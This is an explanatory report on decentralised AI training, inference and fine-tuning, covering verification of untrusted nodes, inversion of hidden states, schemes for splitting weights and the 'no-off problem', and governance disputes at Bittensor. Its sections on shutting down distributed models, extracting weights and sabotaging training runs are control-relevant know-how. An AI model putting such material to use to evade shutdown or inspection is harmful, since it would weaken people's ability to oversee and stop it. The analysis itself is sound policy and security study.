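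Batch size is also the most important assumption in the data-centre calculation. Very large batches waste computing, because beyond some point extra text hardly improves the direction of the next update. In its main estimate, Epoch AI lets batches grow with the cube root of the number of weights. A study from about the same time suggested that they could grow faster, which would raise the limit from 2 × 10²⁸ to about 3 × 10³⁰ FLOP. Epoch's 10-gigawatt run uses batches of more than a billion tokens, which helps explain how it could exceed the original limit. The estimate also assumes 2024 chips and network links, and that all copies of the model stay identical during training. DiLoCo lets the copies differ, so the limit doesn't strictly apply to it, but it has its own penalty as the number of copies increases.

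If the frontier stalled at 2 × 10²⁸ FLOP, decentralised projects would at least have a fixed target. To reach it in three months, they would need the equivalent of more than four million H100 chips running at 30% of their maximum speed. If using thousands of replicas made training take six times as much compute, they would need about 25 million, more than all the AI chips manufacturers had sold by the end of 2025.

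## Why are running and fine-tuning a model easier to decentralise?

Running a finished model takes far less communication than training one, and often none at all. Anyone whose machine can hold the weights can download them once and then work offline. People who fine-tune a model together usually need some communication, but they can exchange a small add-on to the model, or just pieces of text, instead of an update for every weight. Running and fine-tuning both require that somebody has already trained a good model, and so far the best open models have come from individual companies.

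### Open weights on one machine

A model needs much less memory to run than to train, because the machine doesn't have to store gradients or the optimiser's records. People also shrink models by storing each weight in about 4 bits, usually with little loss of quality. Alibaba's Qwen3.8-27B, for example, has 27 billion weights, which take up 13.5 gigabytes at 4 bits each and fit on a good gaming card. Training it in the usual way would take 432 gigabytes. The model came out in August 2026 and, according to 凤凰网's *Hugging Face报告* (2026), a Chinese news story about the model-sharing site Hugging Face, became popular there faster than any earlier model. Epoch AI's collection of findings, *Open-weight models*, includes an August 2025 estimate that models small enough for consumer GPUs match the frontier within a year.

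The strongest open models are far too big for a gaming graphics card. In November 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot AI published the 2.8 trillion weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro, according to TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026). Like other mixture-of-experts models, it uses only some of its weights for each token, about 104 billion. That saves computing but not memory, because the next token may need different experts. IT之家's *月之暗面 2.8 万亿参数 Kimi K3.1 Pro 开放权重，登顶 Agent Arena 开源模型榜* puts the weights at 5.6 terabytes in 16-bit form and about 1.4 terabytes at 4 bits, and warns that people may not be able to run a model at home even if they can download it.

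The previous version, Kimi K3, has the same number of weights, so its hardware requirements are a good guide to what such a model needs. vLLM's *Kimi K3 Is Here* (2026), a guide from the developers of a popular open-source program for running models, recommends eight Nvidia B300 or eight AMD MI355X GPUs. The model "can barely fit" in one eight-GPU B300 server, and it needs at least 16 of the slightly older B200s. vLLM's *Kimi-K3* (2026), a set of ready-made configurations, also includes one for two servers with eight H200 GPUs each, which must be connected by InfiniBand, a fast data-centre network. Huawei has announced support for K3.1 Pro on its own chips, so buyers have an alternative to the American suppliers.

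A university or a medium-sized company could buy or rent such a server. It would be a serious expense, but the owner could then run one of the best open models without contacting anyone. A state that watched internet traffic would see no sign of this, though it might still trace the purchase of the server.

### How far behind are open models?

Epoch AI estimated in May 2026 that the best open models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January. The gap was 8 points on its capability index, about the same as between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Epoch AI's October 2025 estimate was three months. Hugging Face's autumn 2026 report put the lag at two to five months, according to 凤凰网. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures how long open models took to match scores that closed models had already achieved. On 3 December, Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93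 days behind and Amazon's Ergo was 177 days behind.

These estimates agree fairly well, but an average doesn't show the large differences between tasks. A table of scores published by IT之家 probably comes from Moonshot, since it includes several of the company's internal tests. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, which measures how well a model works at a computer's command line, K3.1 Pro scores 65.7%, against 58.2% for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. On a scientific version of the test, Astra leads by 68.1% to 38.1%. The true lag may also be longer than public tests suggest, because developers can tune their models to those tests.

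An open model half a year behind the frontier can still be dangerous. In October 2026, Epoch AI found that open models lagged the frontier in cybersecurity by six to seven months. The leading open model in that comparison was GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai. Later that month, Epoch reported that GLM-5.3 could turn security fixes for Firefox into working attacks before users received the update, for roughly $1,000 each.

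None of these models came out of a decentralised training run. Epoch AI estimates that Moonshot used 5.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train Kimi K2.5, one of its earlier models, which is 12 times as much as all the contributors to Covenant-72B used together. People who want a capable model on their own machines are currently much better off downloading one from a company than joining a decentralised run to train one.

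### Splitting a model between strangers' machines

People whose machines are too small to run a model alone can run it together. *Petals* (Borzunov, Baranchuk and colleagues, 2022) introduced the best-known system for this, a pipeline like those used in training but with no gradients to send back. Each volunteer's machine holds a few of the model's layers and passes the hidden state, a list of numbers for the latest token, to the next machine. The last layer's output gives the next token, and the process repeats.

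Each machine also keeps its intermediate results for the earlier part of the conversation, so it only needs the newest token each time. If a machine drops out, its replacement has to rebuild those results. Borzunov and colleagues ran BLOOM, a model with 176 billion weights, on consumer GPUs at about one token per second.

To see why it was so slow, take a model that represents each token with 8,192 numbers, spread over eight homes:

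- At 2 bytes per number, the hidden state for one token takes up 16 kilobytes.
- A 60 Mbps home connection uploads this in about 2 milliseconds.
- If each message takes 50 milliseconds to arrive, eight hops take 400 milliseconds.
- The next token can't start until the previous one is finished, so one user gets at most 1 ÷ 0.4 = 2.5 tokens per second.

A 500-token answer would take more than three minutes. Faster broadband would hardly help, because nearly all of that time is latency. For comparison, vLLM reports 118 tokens per second for a single user of Kimi K3, a far larger model, on 16 GPUs in one data-centre system.

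With only one user, each home's equipment is idle most of the time. The network can use that time to serve other people, and a GPU can process many users' tokens every time it reads its layers from memory. A 60 Mbps connection could upload the hidden states for about 450 tokens per second. That would be enough for about 180 users at 2.5 tokens per second each, if the GPUs could keep up and no queues formed. Serving them together would raise total output, but no user would get an answer sooner.

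Bandwidth is the bottleneck for long prompts, because the machines can process all of the tokens at once. The hidden states for a 10,000-token document come to 164 megabytes, which take 22 seconds to upload at each hop. Sending the document in portions lets the hops overlap, but the user still waits at least 22 seconds for the first word.

Latency slows generation less if each trip produces several tokens. In *speculative decoding*, a small model guesses the next few tokens and the large model checks them all in a single pass. With seven guesses at a time, Kimi K3 accepts about 4.73 tokens per pass when writing code and 2.61 in creative writing, according to vLLM. If the eight homes achieved the same rates, their speed would rise to roughly 9 tokens per second for code and 5 for creative writing. These speeds are probably optimistic, because vLLM's small model uses the large model's intermediate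 results, which the homes would also have to send.

The number of hops grows with the size of the model. Lambda, a cloud provider, gives the size of Kimi K3's weights as 1.56 terabytes. Holding them would require a chain of at least 65 gaming cards with 24 gigabytes of memory each. At 50 milliseconds per hop, each token would take more than three seconds, and a 500-token answer would take 27 minutes. Owners of data-centre servers could run the model much faster, but each owner could run all of it alone and would have little reason to split it.

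More recent systems try to use the available machines better. *Parallax* (Tong, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) describes one that assigns a model's layers to GPUs according to their memory and connections, then picks a chain of machines for each request according to how busy they are. Tong and colleagues tested it on volunteers' machines and found lower latency and higher throughput than with other decentralised systems. Better scheduling can't make signals travel faster, though, and these results don't show that the system can compete with a data centre.

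Splitting works best when nobody is waiting for an individual answer. Epoch AI notes that Prime Intellect used it in SYNTHETIC-2, a project in which scattered machines wrote training material for other models. It doesn't matter much there if one answer takes half an hour, as long as the network is writing thousands of others at the same time.

### Small adapters

Fine-tuning can change every weight in a model, but often it doesn't have to. *LoRA* (Hu, Shen and colleagues, 2021) introduced a method that leaves the original weights alone and trains a small add-on, known as an adapter. Most of a model's weights are in large grids of numbers. If W is one of these grids, LoRA replaces it with

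**W + B × A**

where B is tall and narrow and A is short and wide. Their product has the same shape as W, but they contain far fewer numbers. A grid of 8,192 by 8,192 has 67 million weights. If B has 16 columns and A has 16 rows, they have only 2 × 8,192 × 16 = 262,144 numbers between them, or 1/256 as many. The adapter can't make every possible change to W, but Hu and colleagues found that this rarely mattered for the tasks they tried. With even narrower grids, they reduced the number of weights to train in GPT-3 by a factor of 10,000.

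Suppose participants fine-tune a model the size of Covenant-72B, with 80 layers, and adapt four such grids in each layer. The adapter then has 84 million numbers.

| What a participant uploads | Size | Time at 60 Mbps |
|---|---|---|
| Update for all 72 billion weights, 16 bits each | 144 GB | 5.3 hours |
| The same update with Covenant-72B's compression | 2 GB | 4.5 minutes |
| Adapter, 16 bits per number | 168 MB | 22 seconds |

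Adapters save memory as well, because only the adapter needs gradients and optimiser records. The frozen weights can also be stored in 4-bit form. *QLoRA* (Dettmers, Pagnoni and colleagues, 2023) used both methods to fine-tune a model with 65 billion weights on a single 48-gigabyte GPU. People with smaller GPUs can use Petals, training an adapter on their own computers while volunteers' machines hold the frozen layers. Since nobody changes the shared layers, many users can train different adapters on the same network.

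Combining adapters from several people can erase their changes if the network averages the Bs and the As separately. Suppose B and A were single numbers. One participant ends up with B = 1 and A = 1, the other with B = −1 and A = −1. Both have made the same change to the model, because both products are 1. But the average B and the average A are both zero, so the combined adapter changes nothing. One way to avoid this is to give everyone the same fixed A and let them train only B.

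Adapters have limits too. *LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less* (Biderman, Portes and colleagues, 2024) compared them with ordinary fine-tuning on programming and mathematics. Adapters of the usual small sizes learned less of the new material, though the models also kept more of their earlier abilities.

Most people who adapt a model don't need a network to do it. Hugging Face hosts more than 170,000 models built on Alibaba's Qwen family, according to 凤凰网. Exchanging adapters is useful mainly to groups such as hospitals that want to learn from one another's data without sharing it.

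### Reinforcement learning on scattered machines

Developers now do much of their fine-tuning with reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts problems and becomes more likely to repeat whatever worked. Most of the effort goes into writing the attempts, which machines can do separately. In *asynchronous* reinforcement learning, they don't even have to wait for the newest weights. One cycle works like this:

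1. A small group of training nodes publishes the current weights, and many scattered nodes download them.
2. Each scattered node receives a problem and writes several attempts at a solution.
3. Software scores every attempt, for instance by comparing a mathematical answer with the known one or by running a piece of code.
4. The node uploads the text and the scores, then goes straight on to the next problem.
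5. The training nodes work out which attempts did better than the others on the same problem. They adjust the weights to make those more likely and the rest less likely.
6. The training nodes publish the new weights. The scattered nodes keep writing with the old ones until the download finishes.

Suppose a node makes eight attempts at a problem and two succeed. If a success counts as 1 and a failure as 0, the average is 0.25. Each success is then worth 1 − 0.25 = 0.75 and each failure −0.25, and the training nodes adjust the weights in proportion. If all eight succeed or all eight fail, every value is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem.

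By the time the attempts arrive, the model has changed. Epoch AI says the weights that produced them are often two to five steps out of date. The training nodes can correct for this by comparing how likely the old and new weights are to choose each token. If the old weights gave a token a 20% chance and the new ones give it 25%, its effect on the update is multiplied by 1.25 (25 ÷ 20). Developers cap this ratio so that a few extreme values can't dominate an update. The correction becomes less reliable as the weights get older.

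The data flows suit home connections. An attempt of 10,000 tokens is about 40 kilobytes of text, so a node could upload eight in a small fraction of a second. The weights of a 32-billion-weight model take up 64 gigabytes at 16 bits, but the nodes only have to download them. This takes 17 minutes at 500 Mbps, and the node can keep working during the download. If the training nodes change only an adapter, later downloads are only megabytes in size. *LoRA Without Regret* (Schulman and Thinking Machines Lab, 2025) found that even very small adapters could match full fine-tuning in reinforcement learning.

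Writing the attempts is the easiest work to hand to strangers, and Epoch AI concludes that it also uses more GPU-hours than calculating the gradients. The gradients take more operations, but the model has to write an attempt one token at a time, and for each token the chip must read the weights from memory.

### INTELLECT-2 and INTELLECT-3

Prime Intellect tried this in 2025 with INTELLECT-2, a model with 32 billion weights. The company took QwQ-32B, an open model from Alibaba, and trained it further on mathematics and programming problems. The run used more than 800 nodes, according to Epoch AI, which in December 2025 called it the largest decentralised reinforcement learning run to date. Prime Intellect discarded problems on which all attempts received the same score, so the scattered nodes had to generate even more answers. They used four times as much computing as the training nodes.

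The run succeeded as a demonstration of the method, but it is doubtful whether it improved the model. In Prime Intellect's own tests, INTELLECT-2 beat QwQ-32B by at most about two percentage points in mathematics and programming, and did slightly worse at following instructions. An independent comparison by Hochlehnert and colleagues in 2025 suggested that INTELLECT-2 performed worse than QwQ-32B. Kryś and colleagues cite this result and say it is unclear whether the problem came from decentralisation or affects reinforcement learning more generally.

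Small differences on such tests are hard to interpret. AIME, a mathematics competition that developers often use as a test, has 30 questions across its two papers each year, so one more correct answer raises the score by 3.3 points. QwQ-32B had also been through reinforcement learning, which left less room for improvement. A fair test of decentralisation would train the same model on the same problems in one data centre, and nobody seems to have published such a test for INTELLECT-2.

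For INTELLECT-3, later that year, Prime Intellect went back to a single cluster. It used 512 Nvidia H200 GPUs to fine-tune a Z.ai model with 106 billion weights, again with asynchronous reinforcement learning. Epoch AI argues that the run's success makes larger decentralised runs more feasible, since the method is the same. That may be right, but the company had already shown that it could coordinate hundreds of outside nodes and still chose a cluster for its bigger project. Decentralised reinforcement learning is evidently possible, but INTELLECT-3 does not show that it was the cheapest or most convenient option.

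### Checking answers from strangers

A dishonest node operator could save money by running a smaller model than promised or by returning made-up answers. Giving the same task to two nodes and comparing the results doubles the computation and doesn't reliably detect cheating. Different chips round numbers slightly differently, which occasionally changes a token. Everything the model writes after that token may then differ, even if both operators are honest.

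Prime Intellect's solution, described in *TOPLOC* (Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues, 2025), is for each node to send a compressed fingerprint with the text it generates. The fingerprint contains a few of the largest values in the model's hidden states, recorded during generation, and takes up only 258 bytes for every 32 tokens. A checker with the same weights runs the finished text through the model and compares its own values with the fingerprint, allowing for small rounding differences. Checking is much faster than generating the text, because the checker already has all the tokens and can process them together. In the researchers' tests, the method detected every case in which a node had used a different model, a different prompt or lower numerical precision.

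However, a node could run the right model over text that came from somewhere else, and the fingerprint would still match. The checker therefore also has to test whether the model would plausibly have chosen those tokens. In reinforcement learning, a node might also pick only easy problems to collect more rewards. The organisers can prevent this by assigning the problems themselves.

In reinforcement learning, software can check many of the answers directly. For example, it can check a mathematical result without having to trust whoever produced it. Advice to a chat user can't be checked this way, so the network has to rely on fingerprints and random checks. Even so, checking inference is simpler than scoring contributions to pre-training, where validators have to estimate whether an update improved the model.

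A cryptographic proof would remove the need for a checker with its own copy of the model. *zkLLM* (Sun, Li and Zhang, 2024) presents a method for proving that a model with 13 billion weights did its calculation correctly, without revealing the weights. Producing the proof took up to 15 minutes, which is far too slow for conversation.

### What the machines can see

Encryption protects a user's text as it travels between machines, but each machine has to decrypt what it receives to process it. If one node runs the whole model, its owner can read the prompt and the answer.

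Splitting a model across machines does not reliably hide the user's text from the machines' owners. The machine with the first layers receives a list of numbers for each token. If the weights are open, its owner can look up every token in the table that converts tokens into those numbers. Machines further along receive hidden states that no longer match the table, but *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues, 2025) shows that these can also reveal the text. An attacker who knows the weights tries possible first tokens until one produces the observed hidden state, then repeats this for each later token. The search is manageable because a vocabulary has only around 100,000 to 200,000 tokens and the attacker can settle one position at a time. Heavy compression or added noise would make this harder, but could also make the answers worse.

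Some data-centre GPUs can keep data encrypted in a protected area that even the machine's owner can't read. Gaming cards generally lack this feature, so it is of little use to a network of home computers. Users with confidential material are better off running a smaller model on their own machine, or sharing a larger one among people they trust.

Privacy is hardly an issue for reinforcement learning on published problems, because the prompts are already public. It matters more for hospitals that exchange adapters. Each hospital's records stay on site, but *Deep Leakage from Gradients* (Zhu, Liu and Han, 2019) showed that an attacker can sometimes reconstruct training examples from the updates computed from them. Averaging many updates before anyone sees them reduces this risk.

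### What fine-tuning can't supply

Reinforcement learning works only if the model sometimes succeeds. If a model solves a problem in 10% of its attempts, the chance of at least one success in eight attempts is 1 − 0.9⁸, or 57%. If it succeeds once in a thousand attempts, the chance is 0.8%, and almost all of the computing is wasted. If it never succeeds, adding volunteers won't help unless someone finds easier problems to start with.

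Researchers disagree about how far this limit goes. In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) gave models many attempts at each problem. The fine-tuned models did better on the first try, but with enough tries the original models solved at least as many problems. This suggests that the training mostly made existing abilities more reliable. *ProRL* (Liu, Diao and colleagues, 2025) reports that much longer training can produce solutions the original model never found, even with many attempts. Even if that is correct, Liu and colleagues still started from a capable model.

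Knowledge is harder to add. A model picks up most of its facts in pre-training, and fine-tuning usually involves far less text. Covenant AI's chat model was fine-tuned on only about 1.3% as much text as it was pre-trained on. *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?* (Gekhman, Yona and colleagues, 2024) found that models learn unfamiliar facts slowly during fine-tuning and become more likely to make things up as they learn them. Training on answers from a stronger model can help a weak one considerably, but this depends on somebody having a stronger model.

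Fine-tuning can improve a strong base model a lot. Moonshot built K3.1 Pro from K3 largely through more reinforcement learning, though it also changed some of the layers. Agent Arena uses signals from real users' sessions to measure how much better a model does than average. IT之家 reports that K3 was 0.9% above average and K3.1 Pro was 5.1% above, which put K3.1 Pro first among open models and 13th overall.

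Decentralised projects can use the same approach only while companies keep publishing strong models. INTELLECT-2 started from Alibaba's weights and INTELLECT-3 from Z.ai's. If these companies stopped publishing models, people could keep using and adapting the ones they already had, but those would gradually fall behind. The best base model that a decentralised network has trained from scratch is still Covenant-72B, which performs about as well as a model Meta released in 2023.

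## Who controls a model that many people own?

A few people can keep the power to change or stop a model even when thousands of others own a share of it. Publishing the weights lets anyone keep a copy permanently but gives them no say in the next version. Tokens mainly give contributors something to sell. Splitting the weights among contributors might give them joint control, but so far only small simulations support the idea. Anyone with the right hardware could help train Covenant-72B, but the run depended on a validator, a storage company and a blockchain that one foundation controlled.

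| Form of ownership | Who can change the model | What owners can sell | Who can copy it | Who can stop it | If one participant leaves or police seize their machine |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open weights | Anyone, in their own copy | Copies and services, if the licence allows it | Anyone | Nobody, once copies have spread | Other copies keep working |
| Token network | Whoever directs the training | Their tokens | Anyone, if the weights are public | During training, whoever controls the code or the payments | Others replace a contributor, but losing the organiser can end the project |
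| Split weights (proposed) | The participants together | Their right to use the model | Nobody, if the protection works | A large share of participants, acting at once | Other machines hold the same part |
| Joint ownership by governments (proposed) | Whoever the agreement names | Whatever the agreement allows | Any member with a full copy | Any member that hosts an essential part | Depends on where the weights are |

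### Open weights

Covenant-72B's Apache licence allows anyone to modify and sell the model. Each person who downloads it has complete control over their own copy but none over anyone else's. One owner can fine-tune the model for radiology while another strips out its safeguards.

The developer still decides whether there will be a next version. Long calls free release a good way for a lagging company to attract users, but expects the company to stop once it needs to earn back its training costs. Not every company has stopped yet, as Moonshot was still publishing its largest model in November 2026.

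### Tokens

Bittensor, the blockchain behind the Covenant-72B run, pays people for AI work in its own currency, TAO. Jacob Steeves, a former Google engineer, and Ala Shaabana, a computer scientist, founded Bittensor in 2019. According to CVJ.CH's *Bittensor und TAO*, the network consists of "subnets", each devoted to one kind of task. A subnet's owner pays a registration fee and sets the subnet's rules, contributors do the work, and validators score it. Covenant AI ran its training on Subnet 3.

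Owning TAO tokens does not make someone an owner of Covenant-72B, whose weights are freely available. Contributors can sell their tokens as soon as they earn them, so the people who trained a model may not be the ones who hold tokens later. If a network gives token holders votes in proportion to their tokens, someone who did not help train the model can buy a majority.

### Split weights

In Long's Protocol Learning, a contributor's share would be a credential that its holder could sell and that people would need in order to use the model. The scheme therefore depends on keeping the weights inside the network.

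Giving each participant only a few layers doesn't prevent the model from being copied. A patient attacker could save one part, leave, rejoin under a new name to receive another, and repeat this until they had the whole model. *Unextractable Protocol Models* (Long, Koneputugodage et al., 2026) proposes changing all the parts every few seconds or minutes so that parts saved at different times don't work together.

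In a simplified example, one machine multiplies its input by 6 and passes the result to a second machine, which multiplies it by 5. Together they multiply by 30.

1. The first machine chooses a random number, say 2, and sends it to the second.
2. The first machine doubles its weight to 12, and the second halves its own to 2.5. Together they still multiply by 30.
3. Both machines delete the random number.
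4. Some time later they do the same with 5, which gives weights of 60 and 0.5.

An attacker who saved the 12 from the first machine and later the 0.5 from the second has a pair that multiplies by 6, which is useless. In a real model, the random number is a square grid of numbers, M. If V is the last grid of weights on one machine and U the first on the next, the change is

**V ← V × M and U ← M⁻¹ × U**

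where M⁻¹ is the grid that undoes M. For Llama 3.2 1B, a small model from Meta, M contains about 4.2 million numbers, far too many to guess. Someone present in two consecutive periods could still link them, so newcomers have to wait for two periods before they receive a part.

Long and colleagues also estimate how likely an attacker is to collect a matching set. If p is the attacker's share of the machines, R the number of copies of each part, S the number of parts and T the number of periods, the chance is roughly

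- **(p × R × T)^S** if the parts never change;
- **(T − 2) × (3 × p × R)^S** if they do.

Suppose a network has 1,000 machines and 12 copies of each of 80 parts, and an attacker runs ten machines. If the parts never change, the first formula gives a probability of 1 after about eight periods. If they change every 30 seconds, that probability is less than one in 10²⁹ over a year.

The protection is much weaker against a large attacker. Someone who secretly ran 200 of the 1,000 machines would have about a 0.3% chance of holding all 80 parts at once, and could keep leaving and rejoining until it happened. Long and colleagues assume that most participants are honest, but in this example an honest majority of 80% would not be enough to prevent the attack.

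The experiments support the basic mechanism. Changing the parts of two small models 10,000 times moved perplexity by less than 0.01. With a change every 30 seconds, running the model took about 3% longer and needed 10% more GPU memory. With a suitable optimiser, three sizes of GPT-2 also trained as well as usual.

They then attacked their own method by combining mismatched parts of Llama 3.2 1B. The combined model had a perplexity above 60,000, about as bad as an untrained model. Fine-tuning it back to a perplexity of 20 took at least 60% of the computing needed to train a model to that level from scratch.

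This falls short of Long's own standard, that extraction should cost more than retraining. If the same percentage applied to a model like Covenant-72B, a thief would need about 2.9 × 10²³ FLOP. Few people could afford that, but a company already planning to train a similar model would save up to 40% of the compute.

An attack needs far fewer resources if the same text passes through the network at two different times. An attacker who sees the intermediate results both times can calculate how the grids changed in between. Long and colleagues consider this impractical and easy to prevent, but they ran all their experiments on a single machine rather than a real network, and they didn't test attacks that exploit clues such as timing.

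### The no-off problem

Police who seize one machine from a network like this gain very little. In the example, eleven other machines hold the same part of the model, and the seized copy no longer works with the other parts after the next change.

Switching off the whole model is much harder, which is Long's No-Off Problem. It wouldn't require everyone in the example to leave, though, because the model stops working if any one part loses all 12 copies. If half the machines disappeared at random, there would still be a 98% chance that every part survived. If 80% disappeared, the chance would fall to 0.3%. But the machines would have to disappear almost at once, before the network could copy the endangered parts to new ones.

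Storing more copies of each part makes the model harder to shut down but easier to steal. With 50 copies of each part instead of 12, a random fifth of the machines would almost certainly contain the whole model. The model could then survive losing the other four-fifths, but an attacker who controlled a fifth of the network could steal it.

Long suggests that outsiders could stop a dangerous training run by joining it repeatedly and sending bad gradients. This might work if the network checks only occasional contributions and punishes cheats by destroying their deposits, because a government could accept the losses. If the network found an efficient way to verify all work, Long thinks the only remaining option might be to physically disrupt communications. Sabotage also works only during training, since a finished model no longer accepts gradients.

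The protection against theft also creates a safety problem. Long and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can inspect or disable the weights, which prevents some safety tests. They add that people could host harmful services "without fear of takedown or forensic analysis". As a remedy, they suggest that participants monitor the model's behaviour together and publish the results.

Outsiders could read the training data and the code, but they couldn't examine the model itself. This weakens Long's earlier argument that decentralisation makes AI more transparent.

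### Governments as co-owners

Long thinks governments could also take part in such a scheme. A smaller country, or its citizens, would contribute computing power to a shared model in return for partial ownership and a say in its design, without paying for an entire model. He names no government that has agreed to this.

Ownership shares based on computing contributed would favour the countries that already have the most chips. A country that supplied 2% of the computing would own 2% of the model. A richer partner might also buy out the others, because the credentials are transferable.

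Governments could instead sign an agreement that gives each of them an equal vote, but it would still matter who physically holds the weights. Suppose five countries own a model:

- If one of them hosts the only copy, it can copy or stop the model whatever the agreement says.
- If each has a full copy, none can stop the others, and any of them can leak it.
- If each holds a different fifth, any country can stop the model by leaving, and a thief has to raid all five.
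- If each holds two-fifths, so that every part is in two countries, the model survives when one leaves. Certain pairs could stop it by leaving together, and some groups of three could assemble a full copy.

If every owner can stop the model by leaving, it can't also keep running when one of them leaves. The countries that own it would have to decide whether they were more worried about being unable to stop the model or about a partner being able to shut it down.

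### How Gauntlet chose contributors

Covenant-72B used neither split weights nor a treaty. Instead, it relied on Gauntlet, the scoring system that selected updates in each round. Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2025), in *Incentivizing Permissionless Distributed Learning of LLMs*, give the formulas for an earlier version, which they used to train a model with 1.2 billion weights:

1. For about five randomly chosen contributors per round, the validator calculates **score = L(θ) − L(θ − βΔ)**, where L is the loss on a sample of text, Δ the contributor's update and β a scaling factor. If the loss falls from 2.500 to 2.498, the score is 0.002.
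2. It repeats the test on the text it assigned to that contributor, then adjusts a running figure, μ: **μ ← γμ + (1 − γ) × s**. Here γ sets how slowly old results fade, and s is +1 if the update helped more on the assigned text and −1 if it helped less. Someone who ignores the assigned text ends up near zero.
3. It uses the scores from step 1 to update each contributor's long-term rating.
4. Each failed quick check, such as the one for late uploads, multiplies μ by 0.75, so five in a row cut it by more than three-quarters.
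5. It multiplies the rating by μ and announces the contributors with the best results, 15 in the earlier run and up to 20 in Covenant-72B.
6. Everyone limits the size of those contributors' updates and applies the average.

The final scores also determine how much each contributor earns. The validator subtracts the lowest score from all of them, squares the results and divides the reward in proportion. If four contributors score 1, 2, 3 and 5, they receive 0%, 5%, 19% and 76%. Lidin and colleagues chose this formula so that someone with ten GPUs would build one strong entry instead of ten weak ones. It also gives most of the money to people with a lot of hardware.

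Gauntlet can reject useless work, but Lidin and colleagues admit that it may miss some malicious behaviour. For example, an update might improve predictions on the sampled text while also teaching the model something its developers don't want.

### Who controlled the Covenant-72B run

The validator had the most direct control over the model, because it decided whose work counted. Bittensor normally combines the judgements of several validators, who put their own tokens at risk as a guarantee of honesty. In the 2025 version of Gauntlet, however, the validator with the most tokens at stake supplied the list of selected contributors and the saved weights that newcomers needed to start. Lidin and colleagues wrote that later versions could decentralise these tasks too.

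Covenant AI controlled the training through its code. Participants could modify their own software, but if they ignored the official list of updates, their copy of the model would diverge from the validator's and they would lose income. The developers could therefore change the step sizes during the run and expect everyone to follow. Participants had no vote, though they could leave if they disagreed.

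Cloudflare could have interrupted the run by closing the participants' storage accounts. But the earlier version of the system worked with any storage that used a common industry standard, so the developers could probably have switched to another storage provider.

Bittensor, which held the list of participants and paid them, would have been harder to replace. CVJ.CH reports that the Opentensor Foundation, the organisation behind the network, controls the system that confirms transactions on the blockchain. Steeves co-wrote the 2025 paper on Gauntlet as a member of that foundation. The next year, he and Covenant AI fell out publicly.

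### Covenant AI leaves Bittensor

On 9 April 2026, Covenant AI's founder, Sam Dare, announced that the company was leaving Bittensor. According to The Block's *'It is decentralization theatre'* (2026), he called the network's promise that no single entity controls it "a lie". Three people, known as the Triumvirate, manage upgrades to the network, and Dare said Steeves effectively controlled them and made changes whenever he liked.

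Dare also accused Steeves of punishing Covenant AI by cutting off payments to its subnets, taking away its power to moderate its own community channels, declaring its infrastructure obsolete and selling large amounts of tokens to pressure the company.

The Block reported that Steeves responded on X the same evening without addressing the accusations. He wrote that the departure would create the first subnets to run "headless", with no company in charge. BTC-ECHO, a German cryptocurrency news site, noted that nobody had independently confirmed Dare's claims.

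Some of Bittensor's supporters turned the accusation back on Dare. TAO Daily's *The Bittensor Schism* asked whether Dare was a whistleblower or had carried out a "rug pull", in which a project's founders cash out and abandon their investors. TAO's price fell 15% to 18% within hours, depending on the report.

Bittensor's own documents support Dare's description of the network's structure. A mid-2026 version of its *Governance* guide explains that the Triumvirate holds "sudo", the equivalent of an administrator's password, through three keys that belong to the Opentensor Foundation. With sudo, the Triumvirate can replace the network's software, including any code that was supposed to be immutable. The foundation's *Bittensor Delegates Charter* nevertheless describes openness and decentralisation as "immutably written into its code".

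Token holders had also lost a formal check on the foundation. Bittensor's *Governance* (2024) described a senate of leading validators, a majority of whom had to approve the Triumvirate's proposals. By mid-2026 the developers had removed the senate from the software, and the network had no on-chain voting.

These documents don't show that Steeves personally controlled all three keys or did what Dare accused him of. The foundation also hadn't completely hidden its role. Before the dispute, Bittensor's roadmap described the project as "operationally centralized" and full decentralisation as a future goal.

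### What changed afterwards

Steeves promised to tie ownership of a subnet to tokens that its owner locks long-term, so investors would see in advance if the owner was preparing to leave. By May this had become a plan for "conviction", under which supporters with enough locked tokens could take over a subnet more than a year old. TAO Daily's *Const Unveils Bittensor’s Most Aggressive Governance Roadmap Yet* reported that takeovers would begin only after someone used sudo to enable them.

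Bittensor also plans to replace sudo with a system of votes. This reform was not simply a response to Dare, because TAO Daily's *Church of Rao Calls for Broader Community Input* had reported on the proposed system in February. Bittensor's *Governance Plan* (2026) sets out the procedure:

1. One of up to 20 selected proposers submits a change.
2. The Triumvirate has seven days to consider it, and two of its three members must approve.
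3. Up to 32 people can then review it, half of them leading subnet owners and half large token holders, who are probably validators.
4. The change takes effect after one or two days unless at least 51% of the reviewers vote against it.

With all 32 seats filled, 17 reviewers would have to object within two days, and silence would count as consent. The Triumvirate could still block any proposal, and ordinary contributors would have no vote unless they qualified for a seat. Still, the review would be a real limit on the foundation's power. A draft of the documentation had described the system as live from 24 June, but on 3 August Bittensor listed it as not yet deployed.

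Bittensor continued to operate without Covenant AI. More than 70 subnet teams attended a Bittensor conference in September, according to BrandingBuzz.Agency's press release *Distributed AI Takes Center Stage* (2026). One of them, Chutes, announced a training run on gaming graphics cards for a model with 8 billion weights, at a reported cost of $6,500. Dare said Covenant AI would continue its work elsewhere.

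Covenant AI had released Covenant-72B to everyone. People who had downloaded it kept a working model throughout the dispute, and neither Covenant AI nor Bittensor could take it from them. But they had no say in whether the network that trained it would go on to train a better one, because the company and the foundation still controlled the training.

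## What can a single state do about a model spread across borders?

A state can switch off a model within hours if a company under its jurisdiction runs every copy. If the model's copies, or the machines that run it, are in many countries, a state acting alone can usually make the network smaller, slower and less convenient, but rarely gets rid of it. No state seems to have tried this with a decentralised AI model yet, so most of the evidence comes from older networks for mining Bitcoin, hiding payments and sharing files.

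### The order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5

The American company Anthropic released two versions of the same frontier model on 9 June 2026. Fable 5 was for the public and had strong safeguards against use in cyberattacks. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to selected organisations that defend computer systems.

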